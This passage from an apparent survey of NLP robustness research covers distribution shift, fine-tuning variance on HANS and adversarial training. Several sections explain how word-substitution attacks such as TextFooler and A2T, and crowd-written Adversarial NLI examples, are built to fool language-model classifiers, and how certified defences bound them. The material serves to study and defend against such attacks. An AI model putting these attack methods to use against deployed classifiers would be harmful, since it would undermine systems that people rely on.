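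The tests with more than half the labels wrong add little. BERT-base scored 88.9% after training on data with 90% of its labels switched, although a model trained that way should get most correctly labelled test examples wrong. Mishra and colleagues attribute the recovery to the labels swapping meaning once more than half have changed. If the scoring accounted for that swap, switching 90% of the labels is equivalent to 10% noise.

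They also tried to remove the wrong labels by training simple classifiers on RoBERTa's vectors and looking for examples whose labels were hard to predict. This did not separate wrong labels from correct ones, because wrong labels were about as common among the easy examples as among the hard ones. The experiments cover two sentiment datasets and random labeling errors. Real annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous texts, and the models might respond differently to such mistakes.

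### New questions for SQuAD models

Datasets that differ in source often differ in other ways, such as the instructions their annotators followed. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, largely avoided this problem by repeating the procedure used to create SQuAD. They collected new questions about Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, posts on the discussion site Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

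Years of competition had not overfit models to the original test set. On new Wikipedia questions of the same kind, scores were only 1.5 F1 points lower on average, and the models that did best on the old questions were generally the best on the new ones.

Changing the source had a larger effect. F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The table compares some of the models with the researchers, who practised on 500 questions before taking the test. BiDAF is an older question-answering network, and XLNet is a pretrained transformer from 2019.

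| Model | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

People lost only 3.0 points on Amazon and 2.9 on Reddit, so ambiguous questions or bad answer keys can't explain most of the models' losses. Miller and colleagues also compared answer types, question grammar and the reasoning required, and none of these explained more than a small part of the drop. The source of the text clearly mattered, but they could not identify which of its features lowered the models' scores.

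BERT-large scored 11.9 points lower on Amazon than on SQuAD, and the ELMo system scored 16.7 points lower. BERT-large therefore led the ELMo system by 6.8 points on SQuAD and by 11.6 on Amazon. Most of the Amazon lead follows from the SQuAD lead. Across all the models, each additional point on SQuAD came with about 1.36 points on Amazon, so a 6.8-point lead on SQuAD predicts a 9.2-point lead on Amazon. Only the remaining 2.4 points could count as extra robustness, and individual models scatter around the trend by about that much.

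In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to over 350 transformer models, with SQuAD as the ordinary data and 15 other datasets as the shifted data. Among models fine-tuned in the usual way, encoders such as BERT and left-to-right models such as GPT-2 followed the same trend. Size made little difference to effective robustness, which supports the earlier finding about BERT and ALBERT. The models were pretrained on different data, however, which could have offset some effects of design. Models that answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning, were clearly above the trend. The best of them did about as well on the shifted datasets as the best fine-tuned model, although it was more than 10 points behind on SQuAD.

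### BOSS and the choice of harder shifts

A small drop in performance on a new dataset may only mean that the new data resemble the training data. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier tests on these grounds, including the popular pairing of SST and IMDB. They averaged the vectors of the texts in each dataset and compared the averages. SST and IMDB, which both contain film reviews, had a similarity of 85 out of 100, compared with 25 for Amazon reviews and a set of tweets.

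The choice made a large difference in their own trial. Google's T5, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDB, but only 49.9% on the tweets. IMDB is easier than the three-label Amazon data because it has no neutral reviews, but the gap between IMDB and the tweets is still large.

To build a harder benchmark, BOSS, they followed three rules:

- The training dataset must be large and varied.
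- The test datasets must come from different sources and have low similarity to the training data.
- Among the remaining candidates from each source, the one that causes the largest drop in accuracy takes priority.

BOSS has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted test sets. The table gives results for four of them. The researchers used DeBERTa for named entities and T5 for the other three. The scores are accuracy for sentiment and inference, and F1 for the other two.

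| Task | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon, 90.9 | SST 75.2, tweets 49.9, adversarial sentences 47.4 |
| Inference | MultiNLI, 89.4 | WANLI 63.3, contracts 37.1, ANLI 36.2 |
| Question answering | SQuAD, 93.1 | CNN news 63.8, adversarial questions 51.2, quiz questions with search results 37.5 |
| Named entities | Wikipedia, 79.9 | Reuters news 69.1, legal text 48.0, social media 45.5 |

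These losses are severe, with T5's 36.2% on ANLI barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. But the results do not show how much performance models typically lose when the source changes, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately favoured datasets on which their models had failed. Several of these datasets also contain examples that people or programs designed to cause errors, so the results mix the effects of distribution shift and adversarial attack.

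BOSS also showed that the relationship between ordinary accuracy and shifted accuracy is not always a straight line. Yuan and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training to get a range of ordinary scores. For sentiment and named entities, shifted scores rose steadily with ordinary ones. In question answering, they rose slowly at first and then much faster. In inference, they sometimes fell before rising, so a model that improved on MultiNLI could get worse on ANLI. The researchers suggest that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap, which fail on ANLI, and learn more of the actual task later. A measure of effective robustness that assumed one straight trend would give misleading results for a pair of datasets like MultiNLI and ANLI.

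Large language models of the time reduced some of the losses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with solved examples in its prompt, scored 77.2% on the adversarial sentiment sentences, almost 30 points above T5. It also beat T5 by 13 points on ANLI, but scored 21 points lower on MultiNLI and 13 points lower on questions about CNN news. Yuan and colleagues caution that its pretraining data may have included some of the test sets, in which case those sets did not test it on new text.

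That uncertainty makes the usual definition of distribution shift hard to apply to large language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) instead measures how users' prompts differ after a model's release, without labelled examples.

Some older tests are still hard. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 19 fine-tuned models on pairings of training and test data common in recent research. In 14 pairings with shifted data, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary data and lost no more than 3 points on shifted data. Many other pairings remained hard, including nearly all those for identifying paraphrases and for checking claims against evidence. No reading-comprehension model scored above 90 F1 on ordinary data and kept a similar score on shifted data.

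### Does success on one shifted test predict success on another?

Researchers often use a single test set that differs from the training data, such as HANS, to judge whether a model has learned an inference task properly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues examined this practice in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025). They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. They then tested the models on seven other inference datasets, leaving out neutral examples so that guessing would score 50%.

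The largest models in the two families had similar accuracy on MultiNLI but very different strengths elsewhere. The figures are averages over three runs with 128 training examples.

| Test data | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (ordinary) | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SciTail, science exams | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
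| PAWS, pairs with similar wording | 48.6 | 66.9 |

A researcher who tested only on SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises much better, and one who tested only on PAWS would conclude the opposite.

Boglioni and colleagues also examined how scores changed during fine-tuning. Two shifted scores will often rise together because the model is getting better at the task in general, so they removed that effect. At each checkpoint $t$, they calculated how far the score $s_t^{d}$ on shifted dataset $d$ was from the score predicted by ordinary accuracy $s_t^{\text{in}}$, and then correlated these differences between datasets:

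$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{in}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

The function $f^d$ is a curve fitted to the checkpoints. Suppose it predicts 70% on SciTail and 60% on PAWS for a checkpoint that scores 74% and 57%. The differences are +4 and −3 points. If checkpoints that score above the prediction on SciTail usually score below it on PAWS, the differences are negatively correlated.

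The correlations followed no general pattern. Results on the same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. This is good evidence against relying on one shifted test, but the correlations need cautious interpretation. OPT's accuracy on PAWS stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing, so changes in it may be mostly noise, which would hide any real relationship. The study also covers only inference, with very small training sets, and the researchers could not establish whether the models had seen the test data during pretraining.

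## How fine-tuning affects robustness

A fine-tuned model may fail on a changed input because the pretrained network lacked the necessary information, or because fine-tuning failed to make use of that information or even damaged it. Experiments that start from the same pretrained weights and vary only the fine-tuning help to distinguish these explanations.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same examples. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

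On MultiNLI's development data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The models differed far more on HANS, where relying on word overlap often gives the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on sentence pairs whose correct label is "not entailed".

| HANS examples | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
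| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All lexical overlap examples | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| All subsequence examples | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent examples | 3% | 13% | 24% |

One model scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects and another scored 66%. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because both started from the same pretrained network. But no run got more than 4% of the passive pairs right, so the cause of those failures must be something that all the runs share, not luck. The most likely cause is MultiNLI, since BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS after training on examples built from the HANS templates.

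Comparing two models by one run each is unreliable. On the lexical overlap examples, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. The difference between two single runs of the same model then has a standard deviation of √(12² + 12²), or about 17 points, so a new design that is no better than BERT could easily score 15 points higher by luck. With ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 5 points. The original HANS study tested a single run of BERT, which scored 0% on the swapped pairs. Another team using the same code could have reported 66% and concluded that BERT understood word order fairly well.

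McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this. The models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lay in separate "basins", regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. The runs had apparently reached different solutions, rather than different stages of the same one.

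Larger models can vary between fine-tuning runs even on ordinary test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After a correction for the small size of the test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. The 15% of BERT-base runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The pretraining task may also matter, since causally pretrained models were less sensitive to the learning rate than masked ones in the 2025 comparison.

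### Learning from the exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue that pretrained models resist shortcuts because they can learn from even rare exceptions. They counted 727 exceptions to the overlap rule in MultiNLI, or about 0.2% of the training data. In these pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it.

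They fine-tuned each model for up to 20 passes on MultiNLI, and separately on the question pairs in QQP. QQP has its own test of exceptions, a version of PAWS in which two questions share the same words but differ in meaning. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
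| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, and removed those with the most overlap. The more they removed, the lower the models scored on HANS. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models were close to guessing and no better than models without pretraining. Removing equal numbers of random examples did not have this effect, so the smaller training set was not the cause. The 6.4% included far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap, so the models had probably also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

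The scores on different parts of HANS fit this account. About 85% of the 727 exceptions contradict only the broadest rule, lexical overlap. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

Exceptions also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary validation accuracy stops rising may therefore stop too soon. The 100 copies of BERT were trained for only three passes, which may explain some of their failures. But longer training did not clearly make the results more consistent. Across all lexical overlap examples, entailed and non-entailed, the standard deviation was 4.9 points in Tu and colleagues' five runs and roughly 6 in the 100 shorter runs.

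On PAWS, pretraining brought almost no benefit, although QQP contains about 247 relevant exceptions. Tu and colleagues suggest that these are too few for models to learn a harder pattern. When they trained models on examples like those in each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly on PAWS, to only about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 21 words, compared with 9 for HANS, and many PAWS pairs differ only in the position of one or two words.

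Very small training sets may contain no exceptions to the overlap rules. RoBERTa failed on HANS after fine-tuning on 48 MultiNLI examples. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that fine-tuning causes this problem, rather than a preference for the overlap rules already learned in pretraining. A pretrained model that answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning, followed the overlap rules much less than the same model after fine-tuning on a few examples. This comparison alone is not decisive, because a model that was mostly guessing would also seem to follow the rules less. But adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduced the problem on three test sets, which supports fine-tuning as the cause.

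### How a random output layer can distort the network

Fine-tuning might also damage what the network learned in pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed that the damage starts when error signals from a randomly initialized output layer change the pretrained layers below. The argument for ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing is based on the same problem.

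They analysed a simplified model in which a matrix $B$ stands for the pretrained network and a vector $v$ for the output layer:

$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x, \qquad \nabla_B \big(f(x) - y\big)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x) - y\big)\, v\, x^{\top}$$

The gradient contains the training input $x$, so an update changes $B$'s output for inputs that resemble $x$. $B$'s output doesn't change for inputs orthogonal to all the training data. The output layer $v$ applies to both kinds of input but adapts only to the changed features.

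For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so the output layer only has to multiply it by 2. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero.

- If only the output layer trains, its weight becomes 2, and the model is also right when $x_2$ is not zero.
- If the output weight starts at 0.5 and everything trains together in very small steps, the output weight rises to about 1.29 and the feature's weight on $x_1$ rises from 1 to about 1.55. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the model multiplies $x_2$ by 1.29 instead of 2.

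Training the output layer first and then the whole network avoids this when the features are perfect, because the error is already zero when the second stage begins. With imperfect features, some error remains, but training the whole network should change it less.

Kumar and colleagues ran their main experiments on images, using ten distribution shifts, such as from sketches to photographs. Tomihari and Sato (2024) later tried the method on text in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They trained RoBERTa-base on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on three shifted sentiment datasets from BOSS.

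| Weights trained | Images, ordinary | Images, shifted | Amazon reviews, ordinary | Adversarial sentences | Tweets | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| All | 85.1 | 59.3 | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Output layer first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |

On shifted images, training the output layer first raised accuracy by 9.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Even freezing the pretrained network worked better than ordinary fine-tuning when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network, ordinary fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 66% for the frozen network.

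The measurements only partly support the mechanism. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the network's vectors by an average of 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The simplified model correctly predicts that the vectors for ordinary images move more, but if the network had treated the shifted images as entirely new, their vectors would hardly have moved.

The benefit for text is much smaller. Training the output layer first changed accuracy on the three shifted datasets by +1.1, −0.2 and +1.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Robustness improved little in this test even though the method prevented most of the distortion in RoBERTa's vectors for Amazon reviews, which moved an average of 2.3 from their pretrained values instead of 19.4.

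Frozen features also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every text dataset in the table, the opposite of the result for shifted images. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (2022) suggests a reason. If the pretraining task is very different from the final one, training only the output layer cannot produce a good starting point. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, so its frozen vectors may not separate positive from negative reviews clearly enough. Tomihari and Sato also tested LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. They got better results on the adversarial sentences (46.7%) and tweets (55.3%), but the score on Amazon reviews fell by 2.6 points.

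A developer can avoid adding a randomly initialized output layer by wording the task as a prompt and reusing the layer that predicts words. Boglioni and colleagues did this with OPT and OLMo 2, but accuracy on HANS still ranged from only 51% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, so models can fail on HANS even without a randomly initialized output layer.

### An extra stage of training and word-substitution attacks

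Fine-tuning a model on a related dataset before the target task can raise accuracy, as it did for GPT and BERT on RTE. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, January 2025) tested whether it also makes models easier to attack. They fine-tuned ten models to detect gender bias, political bias or hate speech, using 600 examples of the target task. In a second version, they first trained each model on 12,000 examples of another of these tasks.

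They then attacked the models with TextFooler and A2T, which uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace. The table averages their results over the two attacks and the three target tasks. Attack success is the share of correct predictions that the attack overturned.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, extra stage | Attack success, direct | Attack success, extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
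| BERT-base | 74.4% | 74.5% | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 71.9% | 74.1% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 76.1% | 76.2% | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 78.0% | 78.7% | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2, smallest | 73.7% | 74.9% | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 76.2% | 76.4% | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 75.2% | 75.2% | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 79.4% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 48.8% |

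The extra stage raised accuracy in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and target task, and attack success in 25. Both rose in 18. For example, the smallest GPT-2 became 2.8 points more accurate at detecting gender bias, but attack success rose by 8.1 points, so its accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%. The flaws in TextFooler's replacements affect both versions of a model, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

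Larger models generally lost less robustness from the extra training stage, but they were not necessarily harder to fool. Gemma, one of the larger models, had the highest attack success rate in the table with or without that stage. Size may not explain the smaller losses, because Turbal and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-2 with LoRA and the smaller models in the usual way. They suggest that the extra stage makes a model forget useful knowledge or learn misleading patterns from the first dataset, but the attack results do not show which of these happens.

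### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Putting the training examples in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, which avoids any distortion from fine-tuning. The models that Awadalla and colleagues prompted did better on shifted question-answering data than their SQuAD scores predicted. But a fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning needs the same model and the same examples for both.

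In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which it could not have learned in pretraining, or put the facts in its prompt. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always preferred names that had come last in its training sentences. With the facts in the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect.

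Prompting was also much better at combining two statements, such as inferring "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Its advantage was smaller on a larger set of connected facts, and minimal when the model was given only the broader category a new thing belonged to. Fine-tuning matched prompting, and sometimes beat it, when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings of the facts and inferences from them, and added these to the training data. Much of fine-tuning's weakness therefore came from the form of the training examples.

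Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for prompting in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from artificial languages defined by grammars, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. They tested whether each model gave higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually did better on strings from the same language. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when that language was close to the original.

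The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues' model had to draw new conclusions from facts, while Ghosh and colleagues' models had to recognise a pattern. Training time may explain some conflicts with older work. Ghosh and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes through the data and used the best one, and they criticise earlier comparisons, including Awadalla and colleagues', for stopping after five or fewer. That criticism is plausible because models learn the exceptions in MultiNLI slowly. Prompting also depended much more on the model than fine-tuning did. Its results improved with model size and changed with the symbols used to write the language.

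Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better than prompting to shifted data on MultiNLI. They treat this result with caution because MultiNLI may have been in the models' pretraining data, and because ordinary and shifted examples are harder to separate exactly in natural language than in a language defined by a grammar.

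## Training methods meant to make models robust

Ordinary fine-tuning uses labelled examples as people wrote them. Adversarial training changes each example in whatever allowed way most increases the model's error, and then trains the model on the changed version. It looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $A(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to example $x$ with label $y$. Suppose a film review has a loss of 0.1 as written and 1.4 in its worst allowed version. Adversarial training reduces the 1.4, whereas ordinary training would reduce the 0.1. The worst version depends on the weights, so the search for it must be repeated as they change.

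Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where a program can make a pixel slightly brighter. Words can't be changed in such small steps, because no word is 1% of the way from "good" to "great". Researchers therefore either make small changes to the vectors that represent the words or replace the words themselves.

### Perturbing the vectors

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add a perturbation $\delta$ to the token vectors $X$ and keep its length below a limit $\epsilon$. Starting from a random $\delta$, they repeat the step

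$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert \nabla_\delta L \rVert}\right)$$

Each step moves $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens $\delta$ if its length exceeds $\epsilon$. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several steps and trains only on the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps, which adds almost no computation because each step produces them anyway.

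Adversarial training with FreeLB raised BERT-base's GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT's largest gain was on RTE, from 66.4% to 70.1%, though its F1 on MRPC fell by 0.8 points. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, by as much as 15% on one large dataset.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only to changes in word vectors. On RTE, the largest increase in loss they could cause with small changes to a typical example's vectors fell by about 40%. They argue that their attacker is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can create vectors that match no word. But this is true only for replacement words whose vectors lie within $\epsilon$ of the original word's vector, and a synonym's vector can easily be further away. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) attacked BERT-base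 with TextFooler and found that FreeLB raised its accuracy only from 6.6% to 8.6% on film-review sentences and from 2.3% to 11.5% on MRPC.

### Training on altered text

Replacing words produces the inputs a real attacker would use, but each altered example requires a search. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) notes that the attacks were so slow that earlier work had to use a limited number of examples generated in advance.

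Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a faster attack, A2T. It ranks all the words from one gradient calculation, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn, and it uses a smaller network to compare sentences. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Before each of three passes through the training data, Yoo and Qi attacked the current model until they had altered versions of 20% of the examples, then trained it on these together with the originals.

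Training on examples generated by the A2T attack reduced the attack's success rate by up to 70% and gave some protection against a variant that takes its substitute words from BERT's predictions. It sometimes raised accuracy on ordinary data as well. Training on the variant's examples tended to lower that accuracy, probably because BERT's suggestions more often leave a sentence with the wrong label.

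Yoo and Qi also report that their defended BERT correctly classified over 70% of the IMDB and Yelp reviews that had fooled an ordinary BERT. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a BERT with no defence can also do well on reviews that fooled another BERT. In *FireBERT*, Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) fine-tuned a new BERT on ordinary IMDB reviews, without any defence. It scored 82.7% on reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool another BERT, which scored 0.2%. As in Jin and colleagues' tests, the altered reviews mostly fooled only their original target, so a fair test has to generate new attacks against the defended model.

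Mein and colleagues ran both tests on MultiNLI. After training on randomly substituted words, BERT scored 80.0% on stored TextFooler examples and lost less than a point on ordinary ones. When TextFooler attacked it directly, it scored 31.6%, compared with 12.7% for an undefended BERT. The tests use different examples and scoring code, so the 80.0% and 31.6% scores are not strictly comparable, but the defence was clearly much less effective against a new attack.

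### Proving that no substitution works

Even a fresh attack can't establish that a model is safe, since a more persistent attacker might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter a particular prediction. Checking every change one by one is out of the question for most texts. If each of $N$ words has $M$ substitutes, the number of altered versions is

$$(M+1)^N - 1$$

Suppose that in "The wonderful story moves quickly", "wonderful" could become "marvellous" or "superb", "story" could become "tale" or "plot", and "quickly" could become "fast" or "swiftly". Counting the original word, each of these positions has three options, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentences, 26 of them new. Eight substitutes for each of the three words would give 728 new sentences, and eight for each of 20 words would give about 12 billion billion.

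Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight substitutes per word, which gave the median IMDB review $10^{31}$ versions. The shortcut of giving all synonyms the same vector would also merge words with opposite meanings, because synonyms form chains. Linking every word to its neighbours put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, which included both "excellent" and "terrible".

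Jia and colleagues instead bound the effect of all the versions at once:

1. For each word, they find the lowest and highest value of every number in the vectors of the word and its substitutes. If the first number is 0.2 for "wonderful", 0.5 for "marvellous" and 0.3 for "superb", its interval is 0.2 to 0.5.
2. They calculate the interval for each number in the next layer. If that layer computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.2 and 0.5 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.4, the result must lie between 0 and 0.9.
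3. They continue to the final score. If the whole interval favours the correct label, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

A wide interval also covers vectors that belong to no substitute, so it does not prove that a harmful combination exists. Jia and colleagues therefore train the model to keep the intervals narrow. For each example, they minimise $(1-\kappa)L + \kappa u$, where $L$ is the loss, $u$ is its upper bound, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the bound.

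The table compares this with ordinary training and with training that adds four randomly altered copies of each example. The IMDB model is a convolutional network, and the SNLI model adds up word vectors. "Attacked" is accuracy against a genetic algorithm that searches for harmful substitutions.

| Training | IMDB, attacked | IMDB, certified | SNLI, attacked | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
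| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Random substitutions | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the attacked and certified figures, so for the model trained with bounds on IMDB it is known to within a point. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. Training with bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

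A certificate covers every combination of the listed substitutes and nothing else. The model may still fail if someone adds or deletes a word, makes a typo, rewrites the sentence or uses a synonym missing from the list. If the list contains a bad synonym, the certificate can guarantee that the model's prediction stays the same when the meaning changes.

The method also does not suit BERT, because the intervals can widen exponentially with the number of layers until they are too loose to certify anything (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*).

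### Certifying BERT by a vote

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid bounds inside the network. They replace every word at random with one from a set of related words, run the classifier on many such versions and return the most common label. If an attacker changes "wonderful" to "superb", the random replacements come from the set for "superb" instead. The two sets overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. For any allowed alteration $X'$ of a text $X$, Ye and colleagues prove that

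$$|g(X', c) - g(X, c)| \le q, \qquad q = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} o_i$$

where $g(X,c)$ is the share of votes for label $c$, and $o_i$ is the smallest overlap between word $i$'s set and the set of any of its synonyms. An attack can take at most $q$ from the winning label and give at most $q$ to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than $2q$.

With three replaceable words and an overlap of 95% for each, $q$ is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.14, so the lead must exceed about 29 points. A vote of 90% to 10% easily passes. With 20 such words, $q$ is 0.64 and even a unanimous vote fails. Long reviews can still pass because many words have no synonyms, and the words in a small group of synonyms all share the same set. The vote comes from a random sample, so the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

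The vote needs only the model's output, so it works with BERT. On IMDB it certified 87.35% of reviews, while an undefended BERT scored 20.1% under TextFooler. Results from a convolutional network show how the size of the sets affects accuracy.

| Largest set of replacements | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 words | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 1,000 words | 67.5 | 65.1 |

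Small sets of substitute words overlap too little to certify many reviews, and very large sets include words barely related to the originals. Results also depend on the task. The vote certified only 24.9% of Amazon reviews, and interval bounds certified 14.0%.

Certified scores from different papers are hard to compare. Jia and colleagues' method scored 74.2% on IMDB in their own tests and 79.7% in tests by Ye and colleagues. A 2022 method by Zhao, Ma and colleagues puts interval bounds on only a shallow first network, then adds random noise to its output and takes a vote. It certified 76.5% on IMDB, 7.2 points more than the next-best method in the paper's comparison, but less than Ye and colleagues had reported for BERT.

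### Adversarial NLI

A synonym list limits both the attacks and the certificates, but a person trying to fool a model can write anything. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. Workers saw the prediction immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

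| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Training examples | Attempts that fooled the model and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
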